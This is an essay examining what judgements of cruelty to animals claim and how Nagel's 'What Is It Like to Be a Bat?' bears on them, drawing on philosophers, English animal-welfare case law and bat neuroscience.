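# Judging cruelty toward minds that perceive differently from ours

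## What a judgement of cruelty claims

Cruelty to animals is mistreatment that makes an animal suffer for no good reason, or that comes from enjoying its suffering or not caring about it. People of almost every moral outlook condemn it, and animal protection laws forbid at least some of it. Cruelty to a dog seems easy to judge, since most people readily understand its yelps and cringing, but cruelty to a lobster or a bat is harder to judge. A bat finds its way in the dark by listening for the echoes of its own calls, a lobster smells the water with its feelers, and nobody can picture how the world seems to either of them. Yet people call it cruel to boil a lobster alive or shut a bat in a small cage. Philosophers of mind, animal ethicists and animal welfare scientists have studied whether such judgements can be right and how anyone could tell. The answer depends largely on what people claim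 when they call something cruel.

Suppose a cook drops a live lobster into boiling water and a guest says that this is cruel. She may mean that the cook enjoys it, doesn't care, or never bothered to find out whether lobsters feel anything. She may mean that the lobster suffers. Or she may mean that nothing justifies the suffering, because a quicker method was available or because no dinner is worth it. She probably means a bit of each and has never had reason to distinguish them.

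One of these claims can be true when another is false. A cook can gloat over an animal that feels nothing, and a kind, conscientious cook can cause an animal agony. The claims also require different evidence. The guest can find out that the cook is enjoying himself without knowing anything about lobsters. Even if she knew everything zoologists know about lobsters, she might still not know whether a dinner is a good enough reason to hurt one.

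Philosophers who define cruelty disagree about which of these claims belong in the definition. Three people make useful test cases. One is a sadist, who boils lobsters because he likes to watch them thrash. Another is a farmer who knows that his caged hens suffer and thinks only about the price of eggs. The last is a cook who sincerely believes that lobsters feel nothing and is wrong about it. (Whether he would be wrong is a question of evidence about crustaceans; for now it is a supposition.)

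### Delight and indifference

The narrowest definition comes from Statman (2022), who in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* defines cruelty as a disposition to take delight in the very infliction of suffering. He identifies it with what psychologists call everyday sadism. On this definition the sadist is cruel but the farmer and the mistaken cook are not, however badly their animals fare. Statman adds that a person can be cruel without properly understanding the victim's moral standing, so believing that lobsters don't matter morally would not excuse the sadist from the charge. He also holds that one can call somebody cruel without first deciding that the act was wrong. He treats cruelty as primarily a trait of people, and considers their actions an unreliable guide to it.

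*Naturalizing Cruelty* (Mayes, 2009) makes cruelty depend even less on the victim. Mayes argues against the common definition of cruelty as the deliberate infliction of suffering. Combined with the empirical claim that only humans can attribute suffering to others, this definition implies that only humans can be cruel. Mayes thinks research should settle that question, not a definition. To show that cruelty does not require understanding what the victim feels, he invents two brothers. Cyrus enjoys hurting people and needs to be aware of their suffering to enjoy it. Seth enjoys hurting people just as much, but enjoys it most when he doesn't think about their suffering, and feels bad if his mother makes him think about it. Mayes expects most readers to call both brothers cruel. He defines cruelty as "a creature's disposition to be rewarded by the perception of injury", and notes that even a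 false perception of injury can be rewarding.

By Mayes's definition, a man who delights in a lobster's thrashing is cruel even if the lobster feels nothing, because he finds the appearance of injury rewarding. Mayes offers the definition for scientific use and expects it to clash with some ordinary intuitions, so it cannot settle what the guest in the kitchen means. But it describes a real trait that people have reason to fear in a neighbour. A man's having that trait is no evidence about the inner life of lobsters.

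People can be cruel even when they imagine what they are doing to their victims. Seth fails to imagine it, but Cyrus does not. A philosopher on the public question site AskPhilosophers makes the same point, that someone acting cruelly may be quite able to imagine the victim's state of mind and simply not care.

Defining cruelty by the pleasure someone takes in causing pain creates a practical problem for people who object to how farms and laboratories treat animals. The Animals Voice's *Some Thoughts on Cruelty*, first published in July 1980, explains the problem with the example of a dentist, who causes pain without being cruel. Even a dentist who causes unnecessary pain through clumsiness is only clumsy, so cruelty in its clearest sense requires enjoyment. If campaigners accuse an animal experimenter of cruelty, the discussion therefore turns to his character, and he can easily answer that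 he takes no pleasure in the animals' pain. The essay supposes that most researchers and factory farmers are not sadists, so the charge fails against most of the people it was meant for.

In the Draize test, a technician puts a concentrated product such as talcum powder or toothpaste into a rabbit's eye and measures the damage. The American philosopher Tom Regan, who argued that animals have rights, held that the case for stopping such tests does not depend on the tests or the testers being cruel (*Cruelty, Kindness, and Unnecessary Suffering*, 1980). In the same article he admitted that he had earlier overlooked a second sense of "cruel", which he called the brutal sense. His book *The Case for Animal Rights* accordingly allows that people can be cruel for what they fail to feel as well as for what they feel, though the sadistic torturer remains the clearest case. His 1985 essay of the same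 title counts a lack of sympathy with another's suffering as cruelty, and enjoyment of it as the worse form.

Under this wider definition, the farmer is cruel even if he takes no pleasure in his hens' suffering, because being indifferent to it is enough. Regan still thought that a theory of right and wrong could not be based on the concept of cruelty. He pointed out that many people who perform abortions are neither cruel nor sadistic, and that this does not settle whether abortion is right. The point applies to farming too. A second farmer might pity his hens and lose sleep over them, but keep them in the same cages because he has a bank loan to repay. He would not be cruel in either sense, but his hens would be no better off.

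Mayes would remove indifference from the definition again, because people become indifferent in many unrelated ways. Repetition hardens some people, but Mayes says he lacks strong feeling about millions of sick and starving strangers without having been hardened. A trait with such varied causes explains little, and he suspects that dictionaries include it in the definition only because people morally disapprove of it. This argument may be decisive for a scientist, but it has much less force against the guest in the kitchen, who is making a moral judgement and can choose her terms on moral grounds.

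In a 2017 defence of industrial farming, the philosopher Timothy Hsiao defined cruelty without reference to the animal. He called an act cruel if it reveals a corrupt character or corrupts a character so that the person becomes more likely to mistreat humans. The idea is an old one. Regan quotes John Locke's warning, in his writing on education, that children who torment young birds and butterflies will harden their minds toward people as well. *Don't be cruel* (2018), a reply to Hsiao, objects that his condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for cruelty and that it is too broad. The condition would count a drill that coarsened soldiers as cruel even if it hurt nobody, but would not count causing the lobster's death as cruel if the person had a saintly character and was unchanged by it. The reply instead classes factory farming as "indifferent cruelty", one of four kinds of cruelty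 that the philosopher Julia Tanner distinguished.

### The person who does not know

People have made the cook's mistake before. René Descartes taught that animals are machines without feeling, and The Animals Voice's *Causing Animal Pain, Taking Animal Life* quotes an eyewitness, Nicholas Fontaine, on what some of Descartes's followers did at Port-Royal in the seventeenth century. They beat dogs with perfect indifference, laughed at anyone who felt sorry for the dogs, and said the cries were only the noise of a little spring. They also nailed dogs to boards by the paws and cut them open alive to study how blood circulates.

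Whether the Cartesians were cruel depends on what cruelty is. If it is delight in suffering, they were not cruel, since they believed there was no suffering to delight in. If it is a lack of sympathy, the answer depends on whether that means feeling none or withholding it. They certainly felt no sympathy for the dogs. But a person who sincerely believes that a cry is the noise of a spring does not withhold sympathy as the egg farmer does, because he sees nothing to sympathise with. The Cartesians were still at fault for how they reached their belief, because they heard the dogs howl and used a theory to explain that evidence away. Their fault looks more like culpable negligence than malice. Although his lobster would suffer just as much, a cook who had never had any reason to wonder about lobsters would deserve a milder verdict.

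According to the same essay, cruelty is possible only where suffering is possible, so nobody can be cruel to a rock or a toaster. Mayes's definition seems to contradict this, because it allows cruelty toward a creature that feels nothing. The two can be reconciled if "cruel" has two uses. When the guest calls the man cruel, she describes a disposition, which he can have even if the creature he tortures feels nothing. Her claim that he was cruel *to the lobster* implies a victim, and there was none if the lobster cannot suffer.

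People can also cause suffering without meaning to. Animal hoarders collect more animals than they can look after, often out of something like love, and the animals starve or get sick. The researchers Harold Herzog and Arnold Arluke, whom Mayes quotes, complained that defining cruelty by intent makes such cases look minor, because the hoarder has no clear intent to harm. When the question is how much an animal has suffered, the hoarder's good intentions are irrelevant.

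### Suffering out of proportion

Cruelty can instead be defined by the act and its justification, as the disproportionate infliction or allowing of pain. The idea of excess goes back at least to Seneca, whom Aquinas quotes as applying the word to those who "exceed in punishing", although Barrozo (2007), in *Punishing Cruelly*, also credits Seneca with the first conception of cruelty as a feature of the agent. Because the definition includes allowing pain, it covers a keeper who lets an animal starve as well as one who beats it. It does not depend on the agent's pleasure, sympathy or beliefs. If lobsters suffer in the pot and a dinner does not outweigh that suffering, then the sadist, the egg farmer's equivalent in the lobster trade and the innocent, mistaken cook have all done something cruel, though only the cook has an excuse.

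The drawback of this account is that someone has to decide what counts as proportionate. Everyone agrees that surgery and vaccination are not cruel, though they hurt, and that burning a cat for fun is. In between, people weigh the same purposes very differently. This makes cruelty an essentially contested concept: people share a general idea of it and some clear examples, but they keep disagreeing about other cases because applying the concept requires a value judgement. More facts would help in only some of these disputes. Two people could agree on every detail of what a lobster undergoes and still disagree about whether a festive meal justifies it.

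Tanner (2015) tries to address such disagreements by appealing to consistency. She observes that hardly anybody favours cruelty, so it matters a lot what counts as cruel. Farming has changed, and how we apply the concept has to change with it. People would call many routine farm practices cruel if somebody did the same to a pet. An owner might, for example, keep a dog for months in a stall too narrow to turn round in, as farmers have long kept breeding sows. Tanner argues that either this would not be cruel to the dog or it is cruel to the sow. Few people will accept the first claim, so they are under pressure to accept the second.

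The sociologist Arnold Arluke gives field evidence of this inconsistency in *Just a Dog*, where he describes how people regard the same treatment of the same species as cruel in one setting and acceptable in another. Staff who took calls for humane law enforcement agencies readily saw suffering in debatable cases, but the agents who investigated did not. The people who complained also disagreed sharply with those they complained about.

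A defender of farming can resist the dilemma by pointing to purpose. The sow's stall helps to produce food, while the dog's owner gains nothing, so the same suffering might be disproportionate for the dog but not for the sow. This reply grants that the sow suffers and depends entirely on whether cheaper pork is an adequate reason. Tanner's comparison works for a sow and a dog because both are mammals and nobody seriously doubts that close confinement distresses both. It works less well for a dog and a lobster, because a critic can deny that the two undergo anything similar. The less an animal resembles familiar ones, the more the argument from consistency needs separate evidence about what that animal can feel.

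### "Unnecessary suffering" in English law

Judges have to convict or acquit, so they cannot leave the concept of cruelty contested. The leading English decision is *Ford v. Wiley*, decided by the Queen's Bench Division in May 1889. Wiley, a Norfolk farmer, had his men saw off the horns of thirty-two oxen close to the skull. They fixed each animal's head between two posts and used a common saw. He said this raised the price of each animal by thirty or forty shillings, and hornless cattle also fit more tightly into a yard. He was charged under an Act of 1849 with having "cruelly" abused and tortured the animals. The local magistrates dismissed the charge, but Lord Coleridge and Mr Justice Hawkins held that they should have convicted him.

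Both judges began by saying that pain alone does not amount to cruelty. Coleridge said this was true even of extreme pain, and observed that people inflict pain in surgery, war and punishment. Hawkins held that, for a conviction, the prosecutor has to prove that the animal in fact suffered and that the defendant inflicted the suffering without necessity, meaning without good reason. Coleridge explained necessity as an "adequate and reasonable object" and required the means to be proportionate to it, so the pain and its duration have to be weighed against the purpose. A gain of a few pounds for the owner did not justify a wound that could cause pain for a fortnight or more, especially when trimming the tips of the horns caused little pain and would stop the cattle goring each other. A farmer who wanted hornless cattle could also buy a hornless breed.

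Neither judge asked whether Wiley had enjoyed it. Hawkins did consider what a defendant believed, and he made a distinction that matters for the mistaken cook. He was not prepared to deny that a defendant could have a defence if he believed, honestly and on reasonable grounds, that circumstances existed which would have justified the operation. A mistaken belief that the law permitted the operation was no defence and could at most reduce the punishment. Otherwise, he thought, animals would be the victims of "gross ignorance and cupidity".

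The judgment did not end the argument. An Irish court had acquitted in a similar case four years earlier, and its chief justice had found the farmer's object "reasonable and adequate", almost the same words Coleridge later used to reach the opposite result. Scottish judges had also upheld the practice. In May 1891, according to Hansard, a Norfolk member of parliament complained that five Irish judges had just ruled again that dishorning was legal, and asked for one law throughout the kingdom. Coleridge suspected that the other courts had not heard such full evidence about the pain, and one Irish judge had thought the pain very temporary. But much of the disagreement was plainly about the purpose. Another Irish judge reasoned that pain is not unnecessary if it lets the owner fatten an animal for slaughter faster or more cheaply, a view he could hold without being mistaken about what oxen feel.

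The next statute, the Protection of Animals Act 1911, kept the word "cruelty". As quoted in *David Hopson v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, the Act used that single heading for both the cruel beating or overloading of animals and the causing of "unnecessary suffering". In *Barnard v. Evans* (1925), the Divisional Court treated "cruelly ill-treat" as meaning the same as causing unnecessary suffering, and held that the prosecution need not prove that the defendant knew his actions were unnecessary. In *Mark Francis Isted v The Crown Prosecution Service* (1997), a case about a dog, the same court confirmed that the test is objective.

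The present law for England and Wales is the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*. Section 4, which sets out the main offence, is headed "Unnecessary suffering" and does not contain the words "cruel" or "cruelty". A person commits the offence if their act or omission makes a protected animal suffer, the suffering is unnecessary, and they "knew, or ought reasonably to have known" that it would have that effect or was likely to. The Act's explanatory notes, written by the responsible government department, describe this mental element as objective, so the prosecution need not show that the defendant actually knew. The notes also make clear that suffering can be mental as well as physical.

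To decide whether suffering was unnecessary, a court weighs several considerations. It asks whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering, and whether he complied with the relevant legislation, licence or code of practice. It also asks whether he had a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal or protecting people or property, and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose. Finally, it considers whether the conduct was that of a "reasonably competent and humane person". This compares the defendant's conduct with a humane person's and does not judge his own feelings. But Parliament's wording still brings the agent's attitude in indirectly, because "humane" describes someone who cares about what animals feel.

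Under section 4, with hens in place of lobsters in the three test cases, the sadist is guilty if the hens suffer, and his pleasure adds nothing to the offence. The ignorant keeper is guilty if a reasonable person would have known better, which is the question the Cartesian vivisectors raise. The indifferent farmer may well go free because, according to the explanatory notes, there would not normally be an offence where suffering inevitably occurs in complying with regulations or a code of practice. Tanner complains of the same inconsistency, but here officials have written it down. *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"* criticises the formula more generally, observing that people now very commonly pay lip-service to the rule against unnecessary suffering, and that a great deal then depends on how they define necessity.

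The hens had to replace the lobsters because the Act defines an animal as a vertebrate other than man. Ministers can extend the Act to invertebrates only if scientific evidence satisfies them that those animals can experience pain or suffering. A captive bat is a vertebrate under human control, so the Act protects it. Under section 9, its keeper must also meet its needs as good practice requires, including the need to behave in ways normal for it. A prosecutor can show a breach by comparing what bats normally do with what the cage allows, without proving that the bat has suffered.

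### What the victim has to feel

We need a few terms to say how much of the victim's experience a judgement of cruelty involves. Perception is taking in information about the world through the senses. Lobsters perceive, because chemicals and temperatures affect their sense organs and guide their movements. Perception in this sense need not involve experience, since a thermostat also registers heat. A creature has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like for the creature to be in some of its states. What such a state is like for the creature is the state's subjective character, a term from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, as distinct from the information it gives the creature about the world. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad.

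A person who burns their left palm perceives that something hot has touched it, and the burn also hurts, which is its valence. A lobster might perceive heat in a way as foreign to humans as a bat's echolocation, and a burn might still hurt it.

The claim about the victim is true only if the lobster is sentient and the boiling water produces in it a state that feels bad. For the claim about proportion, people also need some idea of how bad the state is and how long it lasts. They do not need to know what the rest of the lobster's experience is like, such as how warmth, salt and the touch of the pot seem to it. In *Ford v. Wiley*, witnesses reported that the oxen flinched at a light touch, that one could have heard them a mile off, that the membrane in the horn becomes extremely sensitive when inflamed, and that the suffering would last about two weeks and probably longer. From this the judges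 of the Queen's Bench Division drew conclusions about whether the oxen suffered and how severely, without being told what it is like to be an ox. The farmer's own witnesses did not dispute that the operation hurt.

The severity of a pain can't be fully separated from its subjective character, because how bad a pain feels is part of what it is like. Anyone who judges its severity is therefore making a claim about subjective character, though a limited one. People make such claims about each other all the time. Someone who has never had a migraine can know from the darkened room and the cancelled holiday that a friend's migraine is dreadful, without being able to imagine the feeling. Anyone who judges that an animal has been treated cruelly has to defend the same limited claim, and it is harder to establish whether this kind of inference holds when the animal's nervous system is very different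 from ours.

Differences in perception also affect what causes harm. Bats hear sounds too high for human ears, so a storeroom that seems quiet to the keeper may be full of noise for the bat. To correct his mistake, the keeper needs to know which frequencies bats hear and how they react to them, and he can measure both without hearing as a bat does.

The claim about the agent requires a different kind of knowledge. To decide whether the cook is cruel in Statman's or Regan's sense, the guest needs to know what he enjoys, what he cares about and what he believes about lobsters. If the charge is negligence, she also needs to know what evidence was available to him. That makes facts about the lobster relevant again, because the cook cannot be at fault for ignoring evidence that does not exist.

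### Three meanings of "from a human standpoint"

People who doubt such judgements often say that we are looking at the lobster from a human standpoint. This phrase can mean three things, and a reply to one may not answer another.

Someone who judges it cruel to boil a lobster alive may be relying on human imagination, concepts or values. She relies on imagination when she pictures herself in the pot and recoils. She relies on concepts when she calls the lobster's state "pain" or "agony", words that people learned by talking about themselves and each other. She relies on values when she decides that a dinner is not worth a painful death, or that an animal's suffering counts at all.

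All three occur in *Ford v. Wiley*. One veterinary witness compared sawing through the horn to cutting the quick of a man's finger, which invites listeners to imagine the injury to themselves. Several vets spoke of pain, and one of "extreme torture", without questioning whether the words applied to cattle. And when Hawkins considered how much pain a purpose could justify, he assumed that domestic animals are "designed for man's use", which is a human valuation. The judgment might be open to criticism for that assumption and still be sound on the other two points. The animals' flinching and noise would have been evidence of pain even if the vet had never mentioned the finger.

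Most people who bring up lobsters and bats doubt that we can imagine what these animals experience. The best-known source of this doubt is Nagel's argument that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat.

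## Nagel's argument about imagining another creature's experience

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) was arguing with philosophers who hoped to reduce the mind to the physical by showing that a mental event is a physical event, as water is H2O and lightning is an electrical discharge. He thought these comparisons left out consciousness, and he used the bat to make the omission obvious. He was not writing about cruelty, and animals were not his main subject. In his preface to the book edition (2024), Nagel called the bat a subsidiary step in that argument and remarked that it had since taken on a life of its own in discussions of animal consciousness. People now also bring it up in arguments about how to treat animals, so it matters exactly how much he showed.

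### The steps of the paper

Nagel starts from the claim that a creature is conscious exactly when there is something it is like, for that creature, to be it. He explains in a footnote that "what it is like" refers to how things are for the creature itself, not to what its experience resembles. Peter Hacker, a critic influenced by Wittgenstein, considers the whole phrase malformed. Nagel argues that describing a mental state by its causes and the behaviour it leads to omits its subjective character, since the same description could fit a robot that behaved like a person and experienced nothing.

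Nagel needs an animal that everybody agrees is conscious but whose senses are very unlike ours. He chooses bats because they are mammals, and he sees no more reason to doubt that they have experiences than that mice, pigeons or whales do. He avoids wasps and flounders because people become less confident that animals have experiences the further those animals are from humans on the evolutionary tree. Nagel therefore assumes that the bat is conscious and asks what we can conceive of its experience. He gives no reason to doubt that bats feel anything, and his argument doesn't help settle whether lobsters do.

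Most bats find their way by sonar, or echolocation. A bat makes rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and its brain compares each one with the echo. According to Oxford University Press's *Box Extension 14.1*, the echo's delay tells the mustached bat how far away an object is, and the change in pitch tells it how fast it is approaching. Nagel grants that sonar lets bats distinguish size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as we can by sight. But he says that it does not operate like any human sense, and he sees no reason to suppose that it feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

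Nagel argues that imagining a bat's life cannot show a person what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Suppose someone pictures herself with webbed arms, flying at dusk and catching insects in her mouth. She sees badly, steers by echoes, and spends the day hanging by her feet in an attic. If she manages to imagine all this, she learns only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. She can draw only on her own experience, and he thinks that adding to it, taking parts away or modifying it will not produce the bat's.

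Imagining a different body doesn't help her much either. If she looked and behaved like a bat but kept her human nervous system, her experiences would be nothing like a bat's. They might be like a bat's if she had a bat's nervous system, but Nagel doubts that it makes sense to suppose that *she* could have one. Even if she could gradually turn into a bat, he argues, nothing in her present make-up would let her imagine how the later stages would feel.

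Elsewhere in the paper, Nagel makes a distinction for a different purpose that is also useful here, between two kinds of imagining. We imagine something perceptually by putting ourselves into a state like the one we would be in if we perceived it. We imagine something sympathetically by putting ourselves into a state that resembles the thing itself, which is possible only with mental states. Anyone can perceptually imagine a bat hunting a moth by picturing how it would look. Imagining the bat's experience sympathetically is difficult because the person's own state would have to resemble the bat's.

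Nagel concludes that any extrapolation from our own case to the bat's is "incompletable". We can get part of the way by forming what he calls a schematic conception, in which we ascribe general types of experience to the animal based on its structure and behaviour. For example, we describe sonar as a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and we believe that bats feel "some versions of pain, fear, hunger, and lust". But we also believe that each of these experiences has a specific subjective character, which we can't conceive.

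People often leave out the sentence about pain and fear when they retell Nagel's argument. Nagel says that we ascribe pain to bats, and he does not suggest that we should stop. But he thinks a bat's pain, too, has a specific character that we cannot imagine.

Nagel argues that there is a fact about how a bat's experiences feel, even if we can't describe it. A sceptic might reply that only the general types of experience exist. In response, Nagel imagines intelligent bats or Martians trying to work out what it is like to be human. The structure of their minds might make this impossible, and they might conclude that humans have no precise inner life, only a few general states such as perception and appetite. We know that they would be wrong, because we know what it is like to be us. We would make the same mistake if we dismissed the bat's inner life because we couldn't describe it. So would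 anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about because they can't imagine what a creature feels.

Nagel infers from this that humans can recognise that some facts exist without being able to state or comprehend them. He also thinks that a point of view is a type that many individuals can share, and that one person can often say truly what another's experience is like. This gets harder the less alike the two are. Nagel says, for example, that he cannot access the subjective character of the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, though he doesn't doubt that it exists.

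In his eighth footnote, Nagel places the distance between one mind and another on a continuum. We understand even other people only partially, and we may still partly understand very different species, though less well. He argues that even to form a conception of what it is like to be a bat, a person has to take up the bat's point of view, and if she can do so only roughly, her conception will be rough too. He says he is not arguing that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat.

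Nagel's argument about reduction depends on these points. A Martian who could not see could still understand lightning, because creatures with different senses can all investigate it. Scientists understand it better as they rely less on how it looks to humans. Experience does not seem to work this way. If we set aside the bat's point of view to be more objective about its experience, we move away from what we wanted to understand. Nagel concludes that we do not yet understand how physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, could be true, not that it is false. He adds that we may even have evidence for something we can't understand. In his example, someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly weeks later. She has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how that could be.

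### From imagining to judging

To get from Nagel's bat to a conclusion about cruelty, a critic has to add something. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Nobody can be cruel *to* a bat unless the bat suffers.
2. To know whether a bat suffers, a person must know what its experience is like.
3. No human can know what a bat's experience is like.
4. So no human can know whether anyone is cruel to a bat.

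The phrase "what its experience is like" changes meaning between the second step and the third. To find out whether the bat suffers, a person needs to know whether it is in a state that feels bad. That is a general type of experience, which a schematic conception can include. Nagel argues that we can't conceive of the specific subjective character of the bat's experience. Our inability to imagine its sonar therefore means we can't tell whether something hurts it only if the harm lies in that specific character.

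Nagel has repeatedly rejected the strong version of the third step. In a commentary in *Animal Sentience*, he complained that another contributor, Ristau, had seriously misrepresented him, and said he had never held that a bat's experience is completely unknowable to us. In the 2024 preface, he recalls that bats nested in the woodwork of his country house, and that he was alarmed when one occasionally got lost and ended up indoors. He adds lightly, "I suppose the bat felt the same," which ascribes alarm to an animal whose sonar he can't imagine.

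If we are right to ascribe pain to bats, we can infer that they mind it even though we cannot know its specific character, because a state that did not feel bad in any way would hardly be pain. We could be wrong that bats feel pain, but the mistake would lie in how we read their structure and behaviour, and a more vivid imagination would not correct it. Nagel reports that we believe bats feel pain but does little to defend the belief, so someone who doubts it will have to look elsewhere for evidence for or against it.

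The critic is still right that "some version of pain" covers both a sore toe and agony, so a person who knows only the general type does not yet know how severe the pain is. She needs at least a rough idea of its severity to judge whether it is out of proportion to its purpose.

Nobody needs to know about sonar to judge that a red-hot nail in the ear hurts a bat. *Looking at Bats* (Salzani, 2022) describes the experiments that the Italian biologist Lazzaro Spallanzani carried out in 1793 and 1794 to find out how bats fly in complete darkness. He pushed hot wire through their corneas or plucked out their eyes, cut off or burned their outer ears, and put red-hot shoe nails into their ear canals. Other experimenters went on mutilating bats until Griffin and Galambos discovered echolocation around 1940, so Spallanzani could not have imagined the bats' sonar. A follower of Descartes would have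 denied that the nails hurt the bats, but only because he denied feeling to animals in general.

### A broken wing and a noisy room

Suppose a woman who looks after injured bats finds one on the floor with a broken wing. It holds the wing still, and when she touches the break, it jerks away and tries to bite. She concludes that it is in pain. Her reasons are that the bat is an injured mammal and is guarding the injury, and neither depends on how it perceives a moth. She may also wince and think of a broken arm. That may be why she hurries to help, but she would have the same evidence if she had never broken a bone.

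Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Feel for Flight* reports that an unusual array of touch receptors in a bat's wing gives it feedback as it flies. The findings suggest that neurons in the bat's brain respond to the airflow and help it adjust the wing. The research was about touch, not pain. Still, a bat with a broken wing may lose a whole kind of feeling that no human arm provides. The woman can tell that the break hurts and that the bat can't fly, but she can't conceive of how the wing felt when it worked, so she can't fully appreciate what the bat has lost.

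Now suppose that the wing has healed and she keeps the same bat in a storeroom, where a faulty device is giving out a loud, steady noise too high for people to hear. This time her imagination fails earlier. She hears silence, so it doesn't occur to her that there is anything to imagine until she checks the room with a microphone that picks up ultrasound. (Biologists can measure how sounds like this affect animals; here the effects are only supposed.)

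Once she knows about the noise, she can think of several ways it might be bad for the bat. It might be loud enough to hurt the bat's ears or frighten it, and she has a schematic conception of both pain and fear. It might also drown out the echoes, so that the bat blunders into the shelves or refuses to fly. She doesn't know what it feels like to lose an echo, but she knows what it is like to get lost in fog, and she can see that the bat is no longer getting around.

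Nagel's limit would matter if the noise made the echoes themselves unpleasant in a way that has no human counterpart. The harm would then lie in the part of the experience that she can't imagine. She might still discover that the bat avoids the room, and reasonably suspect that something in there feels bad to it. But she couldn't say what kind of bad feeling it was, and she would have much less idea how bad.

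Flying by sonar may be one of the best things in a bat's life, and a bat in a small cage may miss a pleasure that no human can conceive. A keeper can see that the bat hardly flies, but it is harder to tell how much the bat loses as a result. So Nagel's argument is a stronger objection to judgements about the pleasures a bat loses than to judgements about its injuries, at least where those pleasures depend on senses we don't have.

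It is easy to exaggerate how alien a bat's life is to us. In *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?*, McGinn argues that bats have all five of our senses, though sometimes less acute, as well as echolocation. He concludes that they therefore know a good deal about what it is like to be human. If he is right, we also know a good deal about what it is like to be a bat. Nagel agreed that bats have more familiar kinds of perception besides sonar, though he would add that a bat's sense of smell may not feel the way ours does.

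### What bat neuroscience could tell us

Scientists and philosophers have tried to overcome the limit that Nagel described. Donald Griffin, the zoologist who discovered echolocation with Robert Galambos and named it, thought that Nagel asked for too much. Salzani reports that Griffin called this attitude "paralytic perfectionism", because a scientist who insists on complete knowledge has an excuse never to begin. Griffin proposed that listening does for bats what seeing does for us. The biologist Richard Dawkins went further, arguing that bats and humans need the same kind of internal model of where things are, and that it makes no difference whether the brain builds it from light or from echoes. He inferred that bats probably see in much the same way as we do.

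The inference is doubtful. Nagel had already granted that sonar gives bats information comparable to what we get from sight, but denied that this shows how sonar feels to them. Kathleen Akins, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscience, objected for a different reason. She doubted that bats use sonar to build a picture of the world at all. In her 1993 essay "What is it Like to be Boring and Myopic?" she asked what we could learn about a bat's experience from research on its brain and behaviour.

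Akins called the bat in her title myopic because most bats' sonar reaches only about three metres, and boring because it hunts by a fixed routine. It searches for prey, approaches it and catches it, changing its calls at each stage to get the information it needs next. Akins asked readers to imagine a tiny pilot in the bat's brain, the "wingflapper", who steers by dials that show the range and direction of a target and whether it is worth eating. The dials correspond to real areas of the bat's brain. She then argued that the pilot is unnecessary, because a fairly simple control system could connect the dials directly to the wings without representing a moth as an object in the world. She tentatively concluded that the bat may have no point of view at all.

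Allen-Hermanson's *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* sets out an argument that bats are probably not conscious. The premises are that simple control routines explain a bat's behaviour better than unified representations of objects do, and that an animal governed by such routines is probably not conscious. If bats are not conscious, there is nothing it is like to be a bat, and nobody can be cruel to one.

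He largely accepts the second premise and attacks the first. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the final stage or goes back to the approach instead of starting its search again, which makes sense if it remembers what it was chasing. Some bats choose their prey by how fast the insect beats its wings, and training improves this skill. In one experiment, bats changed their flight and their calls when researchers put an obstacle in a flight corridor, then gradually stopped reacting to it, presumably because they had learned where it was. A bat's auditory neurons respond to simple features, but so do many neurons in the human auditory system, so this doesn't show that the bat builds nothing complex out of those features.

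Allen-Hermanson also objects that Akins drew a conclusion about the whole bat from one of its senses. Echolocating bats can also see. In field studies they appeared to find their way home by trees, fences and rocks, and in the laboratory researchers trained some of them to tell circles from rectangles. Early experimenters had underestimated their eyesight, possibly because ordinary room lighting dazzled the bats. So even if a bat's sonar worked without any experience, the bat might still be conscious in other ways. People with blindsight, for instance, are still conscious even though brain damage has taken away their conscious vision in part of the visual field. They can respond to things there that they say they can't see.

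If sonar is unconscious, noise can't make the echoes feel unpleasant, though it could still hurt the bat's ears or make it crash into shelves. The broken wing would hurt just as much as before. To rule out that pain, Akins would need a very strong version of her second premise, that an animal that doesn't represent objects can't feel anything. Griffin noted that human reflexes such as sneezing can come with conscious experience, so simple control isn't by itself a sign that an animal feels nothing.

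Salzani is harsher, accusing Akins of looking for what bats lack and describing what she found in demeaning words. He also points out that she generalised from one activity of one species. That narrow sample affects whether the evidence supports her conclusion, though her choice of words doesn't. But Akins described her conclusion as a reasonable reading of the science, not as proof, and in her notes she mentioned the bat's other senses, its permanent roosts and its ability to find its young in a crowd.

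### Dennett's reply

Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired Akins, denied that anything important about a bat's mind is hidden in principle. Salzani reports that Dennett compared the bat's mind to its digestion and held that scientists can discover the structure of both. For example, they can infer from sonar's short range that a bat does not detect distant hills by echo. Dennett expected further experiments to reveal any other feature of the bat's consciousness that was interesting or mattered to theory.

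Nagel and Dennett disagree about whether a full scientific description of what a bat can detect, remember and do would leave anything out. Nagel thinks it would leave out what the bat's experiences are like for the bat. Dennett thinks it would already include everything that matters. No experiment on bats seems able to settle this, because both philosophers can accept the same results.

We don't need to settle the disagreement between Dennett and Nagel to find out whether the bat with the broken wing is suffering. If Dennett is right, scientists can discover its suffering from outside, and if Nagel is right, they can still discover part of it, including its general type. A different suggestion of Dennett's would be more of a problem. Allen-Hermanson records that, after reading Akins, Dennett wrote that there may be nothing at all that it is like to be a bat. In that case the bat could not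 suffer, but the suggestion is only as convincing as Akins's evidence.

### People who echolocate

Nagel mentions in his eighth footnote that some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of tongue clicks or cane taps. He suggests that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what it is like to have a bat's much finer sonar. According to Inside Higher Ed, the philosopher Svendsen uses the same ability to argue that a bat's experience is more accessible to us than Nagel claims. Svendsen also recommends that people try to move like an animal and sense the world as it does.

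The second suggestion faces the same objection as the case of the webbed arms: a person who crawls about under the furniture learns only what it is like for a person to do that. Blind people's echolocation is more promising because it is a real perceptual skill. But blind echolocators use sounds that humans can hear, pick up far less detail than a bat does, and process it all with a human brain. They may be further along Nagel's continuum than other people but still not close to the bat.

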